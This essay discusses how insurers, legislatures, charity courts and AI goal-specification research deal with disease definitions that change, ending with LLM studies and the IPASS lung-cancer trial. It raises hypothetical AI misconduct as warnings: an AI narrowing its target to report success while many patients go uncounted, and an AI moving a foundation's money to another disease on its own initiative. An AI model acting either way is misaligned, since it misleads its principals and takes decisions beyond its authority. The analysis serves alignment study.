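In March 2016 the television programme *Four Corners* and the Fairfax newspapers reported that the definition was out of date. CommInsure brought forward an update it had already planned and backdated it to 11 May 2014, which was still four months too late to cover the customer's heart attack. It chose that date because its latest product disclosure statement, the document that sets out a policy's terms for buyers, dated from then. The date also fell midway through the period when its competitors had changed their definitions.

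One of CommInsure's doctors assessed the customer's claim under both definitions and found that it met only the new one. When the Financial Ombudsman Service asked for an opinion under the new definition, the bank declined to give one and blacked out that part of the doctor's report. It later admitted this was misleading. In October 2016 the ombudsman sided with the customer. The bank rejected the recommendation but paid him the remaining $90,000 "ex gratia", without accepting that it owed the money, as Professional Planner's *CommInsure grilled by Hayne inquiry* describes.

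The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates insurers' conduct, then objected that the definition had been out of date since at least October 2012. CommInsure agreed to backdate the change to that month. According to ASIC, by March 2017 it had paid 18 claims worth about $2.58 million under its updated definitions. Later that year the total for heart attacks reached 32 claims and about $4 million. Banking Day reports that the company had internally estimated that the May 2014 date alone could cost between $7 million and $22 million.

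ASIC found nothing unlawful in the old wording. Australian law lets an insurer define its own terms, even in ways that doctors have abandoned, as long as it discloses the definition. But ASIC called the sale of policies with outdated definitions "clearly out of step with community expectations", because buyers could hardly know that a definition was old.

A definition can also become outdated after the customer has bought the policy. Insurers cannot easily change the terms of an existing policy. This restriction stops them from dropping customers whose health has declined, but it also leaves old definitions in place.

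Commonwealth Bank's *CommInsure notes ASIC report* defends the insurer by saying that in May 2014 a number of competitors still had similar definitions, although most had changed theirs, and that the industry had no consistent definition. At the hearings, Troup also argued that customers expect an insurer to set a definition. Kenneth Hayne, the commissioner, replied that ordinary customers would think they had had a heart attack if their doctor said so, according to Money Management's *CommInsure admits misleading advertising*.

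The defence has some merit. Cardiologists wrote the universal definition to find patients who need treatment, including some with small heart attacks, whereas a trauma policy is meant to help people through a serious illness. An insurer could fairly sell cheaper cover for severe heart attacks only. But the threshold was a poor test of severity, because it depended on laboratory equipment and fewer women reached it. Troup also accepted that commercial considerations had influenced the decision not to update it. The original-definition reading excluded the customer, but the current-definition reading included him, and the purpose reading probably did too, since a level of 1.9 hardly indicates a milder illness than 2.0.

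Insurers and customers can disagree about what a policy means even when its wording is fixed. Another CommInsure customer had two operations for breast cancer in 2016, under a policy whose definition of cancer dated from 1998. The definition excluded carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not invaded the surrounding tissue, unless it led to "radical breast surgery". CommInsure took this to mean a mastectomy, although the policy did not say so, and refused to pay. Her GP and her surgeon both considered her surgery radical. The ombudsman agreed with her, and she received $169,305 plus interest.

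Patients can also lose cover when a policy follows doctors' latest definition. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026) requires separate troponin limits for men and women, which should identify more of the women whom a shared limit missed. But when another acute illness leaves the heart short of oxygen, doctors now need evidence of obstructed coronary arteries, or of new damage on a heart scan, before they call this a heart attack. A policy tied to the current definition would therefore have stopped covering some of these patients in August 2026, however ill they were.

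### Rheumatoid arthritis and the duty to review

MLC, another Australian insurer, covered "severe rheumatoid arthritis" under a definition adopted in 2011. During 2013 and 2014 its claims staff noticed they were refusing more claims. In January 2015 the company asked Lesley Barnsley, a professor of rheumatology, to review the definition and a proposed replacement. Barnsley reported in February that even the replacement was considerably stricter than what doctors then required for a diagnosis.

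MLC looked at its competitors' definitions and found none more up to date. It also wanted new wording that would not raise premiums. Its chief medical officer warned in April 2016 that the existing wording was not "serviceable in the Western World", but MLC did not replace it until 30 June 2017.

Moshinsky (2023), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v MLC Limited*, declared that MLC had breached its duty to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly" because it lacked an adequate process for reviewing its definitions after expert advice should have prompted a review. MLC admitted the breach. The court also imposed a $10 million penalty, but for MLC's failure to pay a rehabilitation bonus to 119 customers.

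Benjamin Koh, a former chief medical officer of CommInsure who had spoken out on *Four Corners*, argues in UTS's *I helped expose insurers for denying medical claims* that the judgment made outdated definitions unlawful in themselves, which goes further than Moshinsky did. Koh is more persuasive about the effect of better treatment. MLC's policies required a degree of joint deformity that patients now seldom develop, even when their disease is severe, so most cases no longer met the definition even though nobody had redrawn the category. An AI using that definition could find hardly any patients and report success while many people still had the disease.

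### Which edition of the manual a law refers to

Legislators often borrow a medical definition from an outside body. They can adopt the text as it stood on a particular date, which is called a static reference, or also adopt whatever the body publishes in future, which is called a dynamic reference. By 2019 every American state required some insurance cover for autism, according to Disability Scoop's *Autism Insurance Coverage Now Required In All 50 States* (2019). Several states define autism by reference to the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual.

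Connecticut's autism insurance law referred to the "most recent edition" of the DSM. In early 2013, the American Psychiatric Association was about to publish a fifth edition that merged the separate autism diagnoses. Some people expected fewer patients to qualify, while others expected more. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Health Insurance Coverage for Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2013) would have replaced "most recent" with "fourth". Legislative analysts pointed out that there were two fourth editions, from 1994 and 2000, with different criteria for one of the diagnoses, so some people would qualify under one and not the other. They also warned that the bill would exclude all later changes to the criteria.

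Instead, the act that the Connecticut General Assembly eventually passed protected people who already had a diagnosis. It required insurers to keep these people's benefits at or above the level that applied just before the fifth edition came out. Legislators removed that protection starting in 2016, and the Connecticut General Statutes' *Coverage for autism spectrum disorder* (2023) again refers to the most recent edition.

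New Mexico combines the two kinds of reference. The deletions in a bill before the New Mexico Legislature (2017) show that its earlier law named the 2000 revision of the manual's fourth edition. Under the later text published by FindLaw, people qualify if they meet the current criteria or if they received one of the listed older diagnoses under a previous edition, so nobody loses cover because the manual changed. However, two people with the same symptoms may get different decisions about cover if one saw a doctor before the change and the other after it.

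Even a reference to a numbered edition of the DSM sometimes means a later one. Illinois regulators name the DSM-5 in their rules on children's behavioural health, and the Illinois Administrative Code's *Incorporation by Reference* excludes "later amendments or editions". The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, however, require officials in the state's mental health system to treat a reference to any specific edition as a reference to the latest one.

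The main argument for static reference is predictability. Legislators know what they are voting for, insurers can estimate what it will cost, and a private association cannot enlarge or shrink a public obligation by revising its manual. Some American courts have objected to dynamic references on the ground that they give lawmaking power to outsiders. The argument against static reference is that a law can end up depending on criteria that no clinic still uses. One compromise is to follow the latest edition but let an official intervene. A bill before the Colorado General Assembly (2025) ties cover for addiction treatment to the most recent edition of a clinical manual while leaving the insurance commissioner some discretion.

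### When the purpose of a gift fails

Charity law has a formal procedure for applying the purpose reading. Under the doctrine of cy-près (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a court can redirect a charitable gift whose original purpose has become impossible or impracticable. The judge asks what the donor was trying to achieve and chooses a new purpose close to it. In England, judges must now consider the "spirit of the gift" and present social and economic conditions.

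The classic American case is *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867). Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money for campaigning against slavery and for helping people who escaped from it. The United States abolished slavery before the trustees had spent the money, and Jackson's relatives argued that the gifts had failed. The Massachusetts court instead directed the money towards educating freed people and helping poor Black residents of Boston.

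Charities for a single disease have faced the same problem for centuries. Bishop Hugh de Puiset founded Sherburn Hospital, near Durham in England, in about 1181 for 65 people with leprosy. As the disease became rare, Bishop Thomas Langley reorganised the hospital in 1434 for thirteen poor people and two with leprosy, if two could be found. A bishop rather than a court made this change, but the reasoning was similar, and Langley kept places for the patients the founder had named.

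Repeated small changes can take a charity far from its original purpose. Britain's National Association for the Prevention of Consumption and other Forms of Tuberculosis began in 1898. After antibiotics made tuberculosis much less common in Britain, it became the Chest and Heart Association, and it is now the Stroke Association. Each step was reasonable, but tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and a donor from 1898 might have preferred to help people with that disease.

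Courts limit this drift by requiring that the old purpose has failed. Beryl Buck left a fortune for the benefit of Marin County in California, one of the richest counties in the country. The trustee later asked to spend some of it in poorer places nearby, where it would do more good. In 1986 a judge held that doing more good elsewhere was not a sufficient reason. By that standard, the hepatitis foundation could not abandon its remaining patients just because its money would help more people if spent on malaria.

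### Concepts and conceptions

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that following a speaker's purpose can mean departing from the speaker's own beliefs. He imagined a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has examples in mind, but he would accept that he might be wrong about them, and he wants his children to do what is actually fair. In Dworkin's terms, the father appealed to the concept of fairness and not to his own conception of it, meaning his particular view of what fairness requires. Dworkin read the American constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" the same way, so judges must ask what is cruel and not only what the framers thought cruel.

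In the CommInsure case, the concept is a heart attack and the 2.0 threshold is one conception of it. Troup accepted that before the title changed in 2013, readers would have assumed that the policy covered all heart attacks. The company assessed their claims by its threshold even though they were relying on the concept.

Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, objected in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) that people who adopt a legal text may want to fix their own standard so that later generations cannot weaken it. On his view, the ban on cruel punishments enacted the judgement of the people who adopted it. The objection is stronger for insurance, because insurers calculate premiums from the number of claims they expect under a particular definition. If a judge replaced that definition with the general concept, customers would get cover they had not paid for.

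The distinction also doesn't settle how general the concept is. CommInsure's concept might have been the death of heart muscle, or a heart attack serious enough to disrupt a family's finances. The father in Dworkin's example can tell his children which concept he meant. As a rough guide, a speaker who uses a general word without defining it probably wanted the concept, while one who carefully chose a number probably wanted that number.

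### What an AI agent can borrow

An AI told to "cure diabetes" can apply all three readings to check whether a change in classification matters. If the instruction covers a patient under all three, the AI does not need to choose between them. It can also do what MLC neglected to do and review its working definition whenever expert evidence suggests it is out of date.

CommInsure's conduct shows the risk of letting a party with a stake in the outcome apply the definition. The company saved money whenever it read the policy narrowly, and it chose the first backdating date itself. An AI that judges its own success is in a similar position, because a narrow reading of its target makes the task easier to finish. Such an AI should therefore report how many patients its reading leaves out.

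Some legal rules do not carry over to AI instructions. Courts commonly resolve doubtful insurance wording against the insurer because the insurer wrote it, but an AI's instructions usually come from its principal. Static reference, which keeps the definition in force when the text was written, protects insurers and customers from each other, but an AI and its principal have not normally struck a bargain. Predictability still matters when an instruction grants permission. If a hospital lets an AI contact patients with type 2 diabetes, a later change in the classification should not by itself let the AI contact thousands more.

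Judges and AIs differ most in their authority. A judge who redirects a gift has the legal power to do so, hears from people who oppose the change and gives reasons that a higher court can review. An AI that moved the foundation's money from hepatitis C to hepatitis E on its own initiative would have neither that power nor those checks, and the foundation might not notice for months. Unlike the judges in *Jackson v. Phillips*, who could not ask Francis Jackson what he wanted, an AI can usually ask its principal, and it should do so before it spends the money.

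## Translating a goal into a new model of the world

Courts and insurers start with a written text and ask which cases it covers. Theorists who study artificial agents often write the goal as a utility function instead, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world. The agent then acts to make that number as high as it can. For example, "cure the disease" might become a function that assigns 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill.

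A utility function assigns values only to states in the agent's ontology. If the agent adopts a better model with two diseases in it and no state called "ill", the function no longer gives a value to anything the agent expects to happen. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, and the agent's new model may not contain them at all, which would leave the agent knowing more about the world but without a usable goal.

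Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whichever model it uses. A medical AI would aim for a particular blood test result, for example. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and the test result is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Programmers could also forbid the agent from changing its model, but an AI that could never revise its idea of a disease would be poorly suited to finding a cure.

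### Mapping new states onto old ones

de Blanc's solution works backwards. He looks for a function φ that takes each state in the new model to a state in the old one, where the agent can look up its value. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, meaning "apply φ, then U". φ may also spread a new state over several old states. The new state's value is then an average of the old values, weighted by probability:

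value of new state s = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o), summed over the old states o

The hard part is choosing φ. de Blanc ignores what the states are called and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Take a state in the new model, use φ to find its old counterpart, predict there what some action would do, and translate the prediction back with a second map, φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. He makes the same comparison starting from the old model, and he also compares what the agent would observe in each state. The best pair of maps minimises

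Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' predictions for action x, and A₀ and A₁ are their predicted observations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model has four squares in a row, and its goal is to stand on the one at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search from random starting points gave this as the best result of ten runs:

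| New square | Old counterpart | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | Square 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Square 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Square 2 or square 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | Square 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | Square 4 | 1 |

So the agent walks to the right end, which is what nearly anyone would have wanted. But this example is easy because the agent can recognise the goal square by sight in both models. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the new second square would have had a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5. The middle square would get that value because it is equally far from both ends, not because a programmer decided it was half as good.

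de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is too slow for large ontologies. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change. That is a serious gap for medicine, where a new test is often what reveals a split in the first place.

### A disease that splits in two

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the method could work when a disease is split in two. Suppose an AI's old model has two states, healthy (value 1) and ill (value 0). Its new model has three states, healthy, D1 and D2, where D1 and D2 are the parts of the old disease. The AI observes only the result of a blood test. In the old model, the test is abnormal for every ill patient and for no healthy one. In the new model, it is abnormal for every D1 patient and for 60% of D2 patients.

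The old model can reproduce the D1 results only if φ sends D1 to "ill". It reproduces the D2 results best if φ sends D2 to "ill" with probability 0.6 and to "healthy" with probability 0.4. (This uses only the observation part of de Blanc's formula.) The values follow:

| New state | Probability of "healthy" | Probability of "ill" | Value | Gain from a cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
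| D1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The AI would therefore treat a D2 cure as worth 60% of a D1 cure. Given a choice between curing 1,000 people with D1 and 1,500 people with D2, it would choose D1, because 1,500 D2 cures would be worth only 900 D1 cures.

The 0.6 comes only from a blood test and doesn't account for how much D2 patients suffer or whether they die. Many people with hepatitis C feel well for decades while the virus scars their livers, so a model built on symptoms would have placed them close to "healthy" and given their cure a low value. A model built on glucose could lead to the opposite mistake for people with the GCK mutation, because it would place them close to "ill".

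Including survival and pain in the old model would help, because φ would then match patients on those as well. But the formula adds up every kind of mismatch in the same way, so a good match on routine tests could still outweigh a bad match on survival.

Another limit is that a weighted average of 0 and 1 always lies between 0 and 1, however good the data. If D2 proves far worse than anything the principal had in mind when choosing 0 for "ill", its value still can't fall below 0, and curing it can't gain more than 1.

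### Letting the parts inherit the value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposes a much simpler default. If something people value turns out to consist of other things, those things inherit its value unless there is a reason to decide otherwise. D1 and D2 would both have a value of 0, curing either would gain 1, and the 1,500 people with D2 would come first. In de Blanc's terms, this default is a φ that maps both D1 and D2 to "ill" with certainty.

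Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* uses the example of people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because "real" heat doesn't exist, or they could keep valuing heat, now knowing what it is made of. Logic doesn't force the choice, since an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles. The argument is meant for people who still care about warmth and haven't yet settled on a rule. Learning what heat consists of gives them no reason to stop wanting it.

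This seems right for most medical discoveries. Nobody at the hepatitis foundation would have cared less about the transfusion patients after learning that a virus had made them ill. Arbital also suggests the useful test of asking what people would have come to value if they had always known the truth. An AI could ask what the foundation would have written in 1985 if its founders had grown up knowing about hepatitis C and hepatitis E.

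The default doesn't settle Yudkowsky's harder cases. He imagines a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, by programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. When the machine learns nuclear physics, it has to attach its goal to the new description, a step he calls utility rebinding. The obvious choice is to count any nucleus with six protons as carbon, which would include carbon-14. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Even complete knowledge of carbon-14 might not tell the machine whether to count it. A jeweller probably wouldn't mind a few such atoms, but someone who wanted the diamond for a radiation detector might, because carbon-14 is radioactive.

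Another hard case is a person who valued "warmth" and lumped together the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers. By default, both kinds of heat inherit the value. But the person might decide, on learning how different they are, that only the fire ever mattered. Medicine has a fairly close parallel in the broad Greek use of "diabetes". An AI that applied the default to a goal from that period would keep counting diabetes insipidus as part of its target. That might be what the Greek physicians would have wanted, since all these patients had come to them with the same complaint, but it would be a strange way to read the instruction of a modern diabetes charity.

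The default can also preserve an error. Physicists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone who liked warmth might have concluded that caloric was the thing to value. After the theory failed, it would be silly for that person to value the nearest surviving thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. It is better to go back to the liking for warmth and start again from there. Similarly, a clinic whose stated goal was to remove the misnamed "cysts" in polycystic ovary syndrome would do better to go back to the wish that its patients be well.

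Arbital leaves open how far back to go. People arrive at many of their considered goals partly through false beliefs, and rejecting all of those goals would discard a lot that they rightly care about. To apply the rule, the AI has to know which parts of the principal's goal depended on the error. It may be able to learn that from the principal's records, but not from studying the disease.

### Features that come apart

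The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from smaller changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), which he wrote with Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, uses the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unconsciousness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. Surgeons now stop hearts during transplants, and the patients recover. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest the surgeons for causing deaths.

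On this view, nearly every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of features that usually occur together. Model splintering happens when the features stop occurring together and the old label no longer fits well. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues argue that an AI can get this wrong even without a scientific revolution. They mention a program that appeared to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on X-rays. It had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, so it was no use for untreated patients.

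In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong says that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. The concept of energy used before relativity has an obvious successor in relativity. "It feels hot today" has at least two, the physicist's definition of temperature and the neuroscientist's account of how people feel heat. Non-A, non-B hepatitis seems more like the second example, because it has more than one successor.

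Armstrong also proposes a way to find the categories that could replace the old one. His simplest test uses pictures of two digits, one above the other. Every training picture shows either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". A person sees two features that could explain the label, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could find hundreds, because each curve of each digit could also explain it. New pictures without labels narrow the choice. If some of them show a zero above a one, the two digits no longer match, and the program should produce two candidate rules, one based on the top digit and one based on the bottom digit.

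In medicine, the equivalent of the new pictures might be a batch of patients with inflamed livers and negative tests who have never had a transfusion. An AI with the 1985 instruction would then list several candidate goals, such as curing the blood-borne infection, curing every viral cause and curing all unexplained hepatitis. This list is better than a single φ value, like 0.4 for D2, which hides disagreement about what the goal was. The AI can put the list to its principal, who can see exactly which patients the disagreement concerns.

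It is unclear how well this works outside simple tests. In CoinRun, a platform game that researchers use to study goals, the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers move it, trained agents tend to ignore it and run right. *CoinRun* (2023) applies ACE, an algorithm from Armstrong's group, to this problem and describes success in one test environment as "a good start". Armstrong says in the interview that no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or must fail for human values. He considers this mainly a question for experiment.

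### When a translation is certain to exist

Some translations are easy. In July 2023 liver specialists replaced the term "non-alcoholic fatty liver disease" with "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease" and gave a separate name to the disease in patients who also drink a substantial amount. *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)* describes an automated laboratory system that had to adopt the change. Each of its old categories corresponded to one new category, so its operators could update its advice quickly and send users a newsletter. It also helped that nearly 99% of patients with the old diagnosis meet the new criteria, according to *Advancing non-alcoholic fatty liver disease prediction*.

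It would be useful to know in advance which categories will survive a change of theory this well. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical answer. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables, or latents. A disease is a latent in this sense, because doctors infer it from symptoms and tests. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

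- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature is an example. Any small region of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature of the whole. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no information about another region some distance away.

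Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latent to satisfy mediation too. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Because Bob's latent mediates, it must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice's latent is natural, either observation alone reveals it, so it is part of that shared information and Bob could work it out. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's is a function of his in both cases only if each observation reveals it.

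If the old category is a function of the new ones, φ can map each new state to one old state with certainty, without fractional probabilities such as 0.6.

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss diseases, but their conditions are easy to apply to one. In an imaginary group of 100 patients with non-A, non-B hepatitis, half have hepatitis C and half have hepatitis E. The two observations are whether the patient had a transfusion and whether the illness lasts.

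| | Had a transfusion | No transfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 45 patients, 36 with lasting illness | 5 patients, 4 with lasting illness |
| Hepatitis E | 5 patients, none with lasting illness | 45 patients, none with lasting illness |
| All | 50 patients, 36 with lasting illness (72%) | 50 patients, 4 with lasting illness (8%) |

All 100 patients share the old label, but having had a transfusion still predicts whether the illness lasts, so the label fails mediation. Classifying patients by virus passes, because 80% of hepatitis C patients have a lasting illness with or without a transfusion, and no hepatitis E patients do. An AI that found in hospital records that transfusions predict lasting illness among patients with the same label could suspect a split without knowing anything about viruses.

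However, symptoms can also stay correlated within a single disease because some patients have had it longer or more severely. Someone with advanced liver damage is likely to be more tired and more jaundiced, but that doesn't make advanced damage a separate disease. If a disease label doesn't fully explain why symptoms are correlated, it leaves something out, which might be a second disease or only a difference in severity.

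Redundancy is harder to satisfy. In the table, a transfusion indicates hepatitis C only nine times in ten. The theorem allows for approximation, with an error bound, in bits, equal to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here the redundancy error is about 0.47 bits, so the bound is about 0.94. Complete uncertainty about which of two equally common viruses a patient has is 1 bit, so the guarantee is nearly useless. If doctors took two blood samples from each patient and used a modern test for the virus, either sample would identify it and the guarantee would be strong. Whether a disease counts as natural therefore depends partly on what doctors can measure.

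The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations. A principal from 1985 and an AI in 2026 would disagree about many things, including which patients will recover after a course of tablets. The guarantee applies only to observations that the old theory already predicted correctly. It also concerns only whether the AI can express the old category in new terms, not whether each part of that category deserves the same effort.

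*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) offers another formal account of when concepts should split or merge. When two concepts could each explain part of a new experience, that part is assigned to the one that gives the shorter description. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description, so a program would have to estimate it using data compression or a trained model. The criterion is sensible for science, but like de Blanc's, it rewards prediction. A rare and deadly form of a disease might stay inside a larger, milder category because keeping it there would add so little to the length of the records.

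### Language models and changed concepts

A reader could fairly object that none of this describes the AI systems people use. A language model has no written list of states with a number beside each one. It learned the word "hepatitis" from text about patients, viruses, history and disputes over names. It still works after it learns that a disease has split, and it can give a sensible answer when asked what an instruction from 1985 would mean today.

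The objection succeeds, at least for most current systems, against the literal form of the crisis, in which the agent is left with no usable goal. But some agents do have the explicit parts that de Blanc described. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents one, designed for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, that keeps a description of the types of object it has found, a list of candidate goals and a reward model written in Python. If the agent revised its types of object, its reward program could still refer to types that were no longer in the description.

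An agent can also have a model of the world that nobody wrote down. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can pursue a range of goals, its behaviour determines, up to some error, a model of how its environment responds to actions. The lack of an explicit ontology is therefore less reassuring, because the agent may still have to translate its goal when its implicit model changes. The result is about the agent's model and not its values, so it doesn't show that language models have hidden utility functions.

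A language model still has to extend the old goal to new cases, and it can do so wrongly while writing fluently about every case. The agents in CoinRun similarly kept playing competently but ran past the coin. A goal that is slightly wrong after a change may even be more dangerous than one that breaks down completely, because people are less likely to notice the error.

Recent experiments give some idea of how often models mishandle changed concepts. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. Incomplete answers were often still clinically correct, as were 91.6% of the model's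 answers overall. But two clinicians who checked 300 answers from the tests judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong.

Zeng and colleagues examined the errors of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail and found that how often it kept outdated content depended on the kind of revision. It did so in 3.0% of its answers when the guideline had simply added a recommendation, 10.6% when the guideline had widened the group of eligible patients, and 9.2% when it had narrowed the group. These last two kinds of revision are the most like a change in a disease category. Telling the model to prioritise the new evidence reduced outdated content overall from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't measurably increase the share of revisions it applied in full. The gap between recognising and applying a change was smaller for the GPT-5.6 models than for the open ones, so later models may well do better.

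Defining a word explicitly in the instruction helps, but a model may stop following the definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a model to interpret one word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse", and then asked it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Across 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this example) from 0% to 59%. When they added one ordinary sentence about a mouse, the model went back to preferring "mouse", although the same sentence had almost no effect without the instruction.

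The experiment tested one mid-sized model, and swapping mice for letters is much odder than updating the name of a disease. Still, an AI working through a hospital's archive would see the old usage thousands of times after reading the new definition once.

Models also miss changes altogether. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built a set of 512 questions on which medical consensus had changed, and all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a real split as one example of how outdated knowledge can lead to errors. Since January 2025, the staging rules for lung cancer have divided N2 disease, in which the cancer has reached certain lymph nodes in the chest, into N2a for one group of nodes and N2b for several. A model that has only the category "N2" will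 lump together patients whom doctors now separate.

Recovering the old meaning is even harder for a model. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 questions from successive versions of medical guidelines. Models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on what earlier versions had recommended as they were on the current version. In a separate test, the researchers asked about each year from 2000 to 2026 to see whether a model changed its answer when the guideline changed. GPT-5 did best of five models, but got the whole pattern right in only 3.6% of cases. Search tools raised its accuracy on the older guidelines from 38% to at most 52%.

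These models were not the newest, and a guideline is more obscure than the definition of a major disease. But an AI must know the 1985 meaning of "non-A, non-B hepatitis" to apply it, so the foundation would be wise to keep the original definition with the instruction.

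## Treatment aims when the parts respond differently

If each part of a split disease inherits the value of the whole, the patients in every part matter. But that doesn't settle what an AI should do when a treatment helps patients in one part and harms those in another, or when the AI can work on only one part at a time.

Effect heterogeneity means that a treatment's effect differs between groups of patients. Trials usually report an average effect, which can hide the difference. Suppose a cancer drug gives 60% of patients five extra months and costs the other 40% four months. The average gain is

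0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4 months

so the drug looks modestly useful, although it harms two patients in five. The average also depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital where only 15% belong to the group that gains, the same drug costs the average patient 2.65 months. Two careful trials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about one drug.

The average effect is a reasonable guide while nobody can tell the groups apart, because a new patient has a 60% chance of being in the group that benefits. Once a test can identify the groups, giving everyone the drug means knowingly harming some patients.

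### The IPASS lung cancer trial

Some lung tumours have a mutation in the gene for EGFR, a cell-surface protein that drives cell growth. The drug gefitinib blocks this protein. Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*, compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in a trial called IPASS. They enrolled 1,217 patients with advanced adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer, at 87 centres in East Asia. Nearly all had never smoked, and most of the rest had smoked lightly and quit long before. The trial randomly assigned patients to daily gefitinib tablets or up to six cycles of chemotherapy. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies.

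The investigators summarised the results as hazard ratios. Here, the hazard ratio is the rate at which patients still free of progression get worse or die on gefitinib, divided by the same rate on chemotherapy. A ratio below 1 means gefitinib is doing better. If 10 in every 1,000 such patients on chemotherapy got worse or died in a given week, a ratio of 0.74 would mean about 7 in every 1,000 did on gefitinib.

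The hazard ratio for the whole trial was 0.74, which clearly favored gefitinib. Yet the median time to progression was almost the same, at 5.7 months on gefitinib and 5.8 on chemotherapy. Chemotherapy did better for the first six months, and gefitinib after that. At one year, 24.9% of the gefitinib patients were free of progression, compared with 6.7% of the chemotherapy patients.

The tumour samples explain this pattern. The hazard ratio was 0.48 in the 261 patients with an EGFR mutation and 2.85 in the 176 without one. In the example above, about 5 in every 1,000 patients with the mutation would get worse each week, compared with about 28 in every 1,000 without it. Patients without the mutation got worse quickly on gefitinib, which accounts for chemotherapy's early lead, while patients with it kept the drug's benefit for much longer. Only one of the 91 patients without the mutation who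 took gefitinib had a tumour shrink enough to count as a response.

Mok and colleagues had usable mutation results for only 437 patients, just over a third of the total. But those patients resembled the rest in age, sex and other characteristics, and the comparison by mutation was part of the original plan. A later trial also supports the finding for patients with the mutation. In *Gefitinib or chemotherapy for non-small-cell lung cancer with mutated EGFR* (2010), which enrolled only such patients, the median time to progression was 10.8 months on gefitinib and 5.4 months on chemotherapy.

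The IPASS investigators chose non-smokers with adenocarcinoma because earlier studies suggested that gefitinib worked best in them. These features were a rough substitute for the mutation, which about 60% of the tested tumours had. In two trials that did not select patients this way, the mutation rates were 12.1% and 14.8%. With so few mutated tumours, the average result might well have favoured chemotherapy. A commentator in CancerNetwork warned that selecting patients by clinical features could harm those without the mutation.

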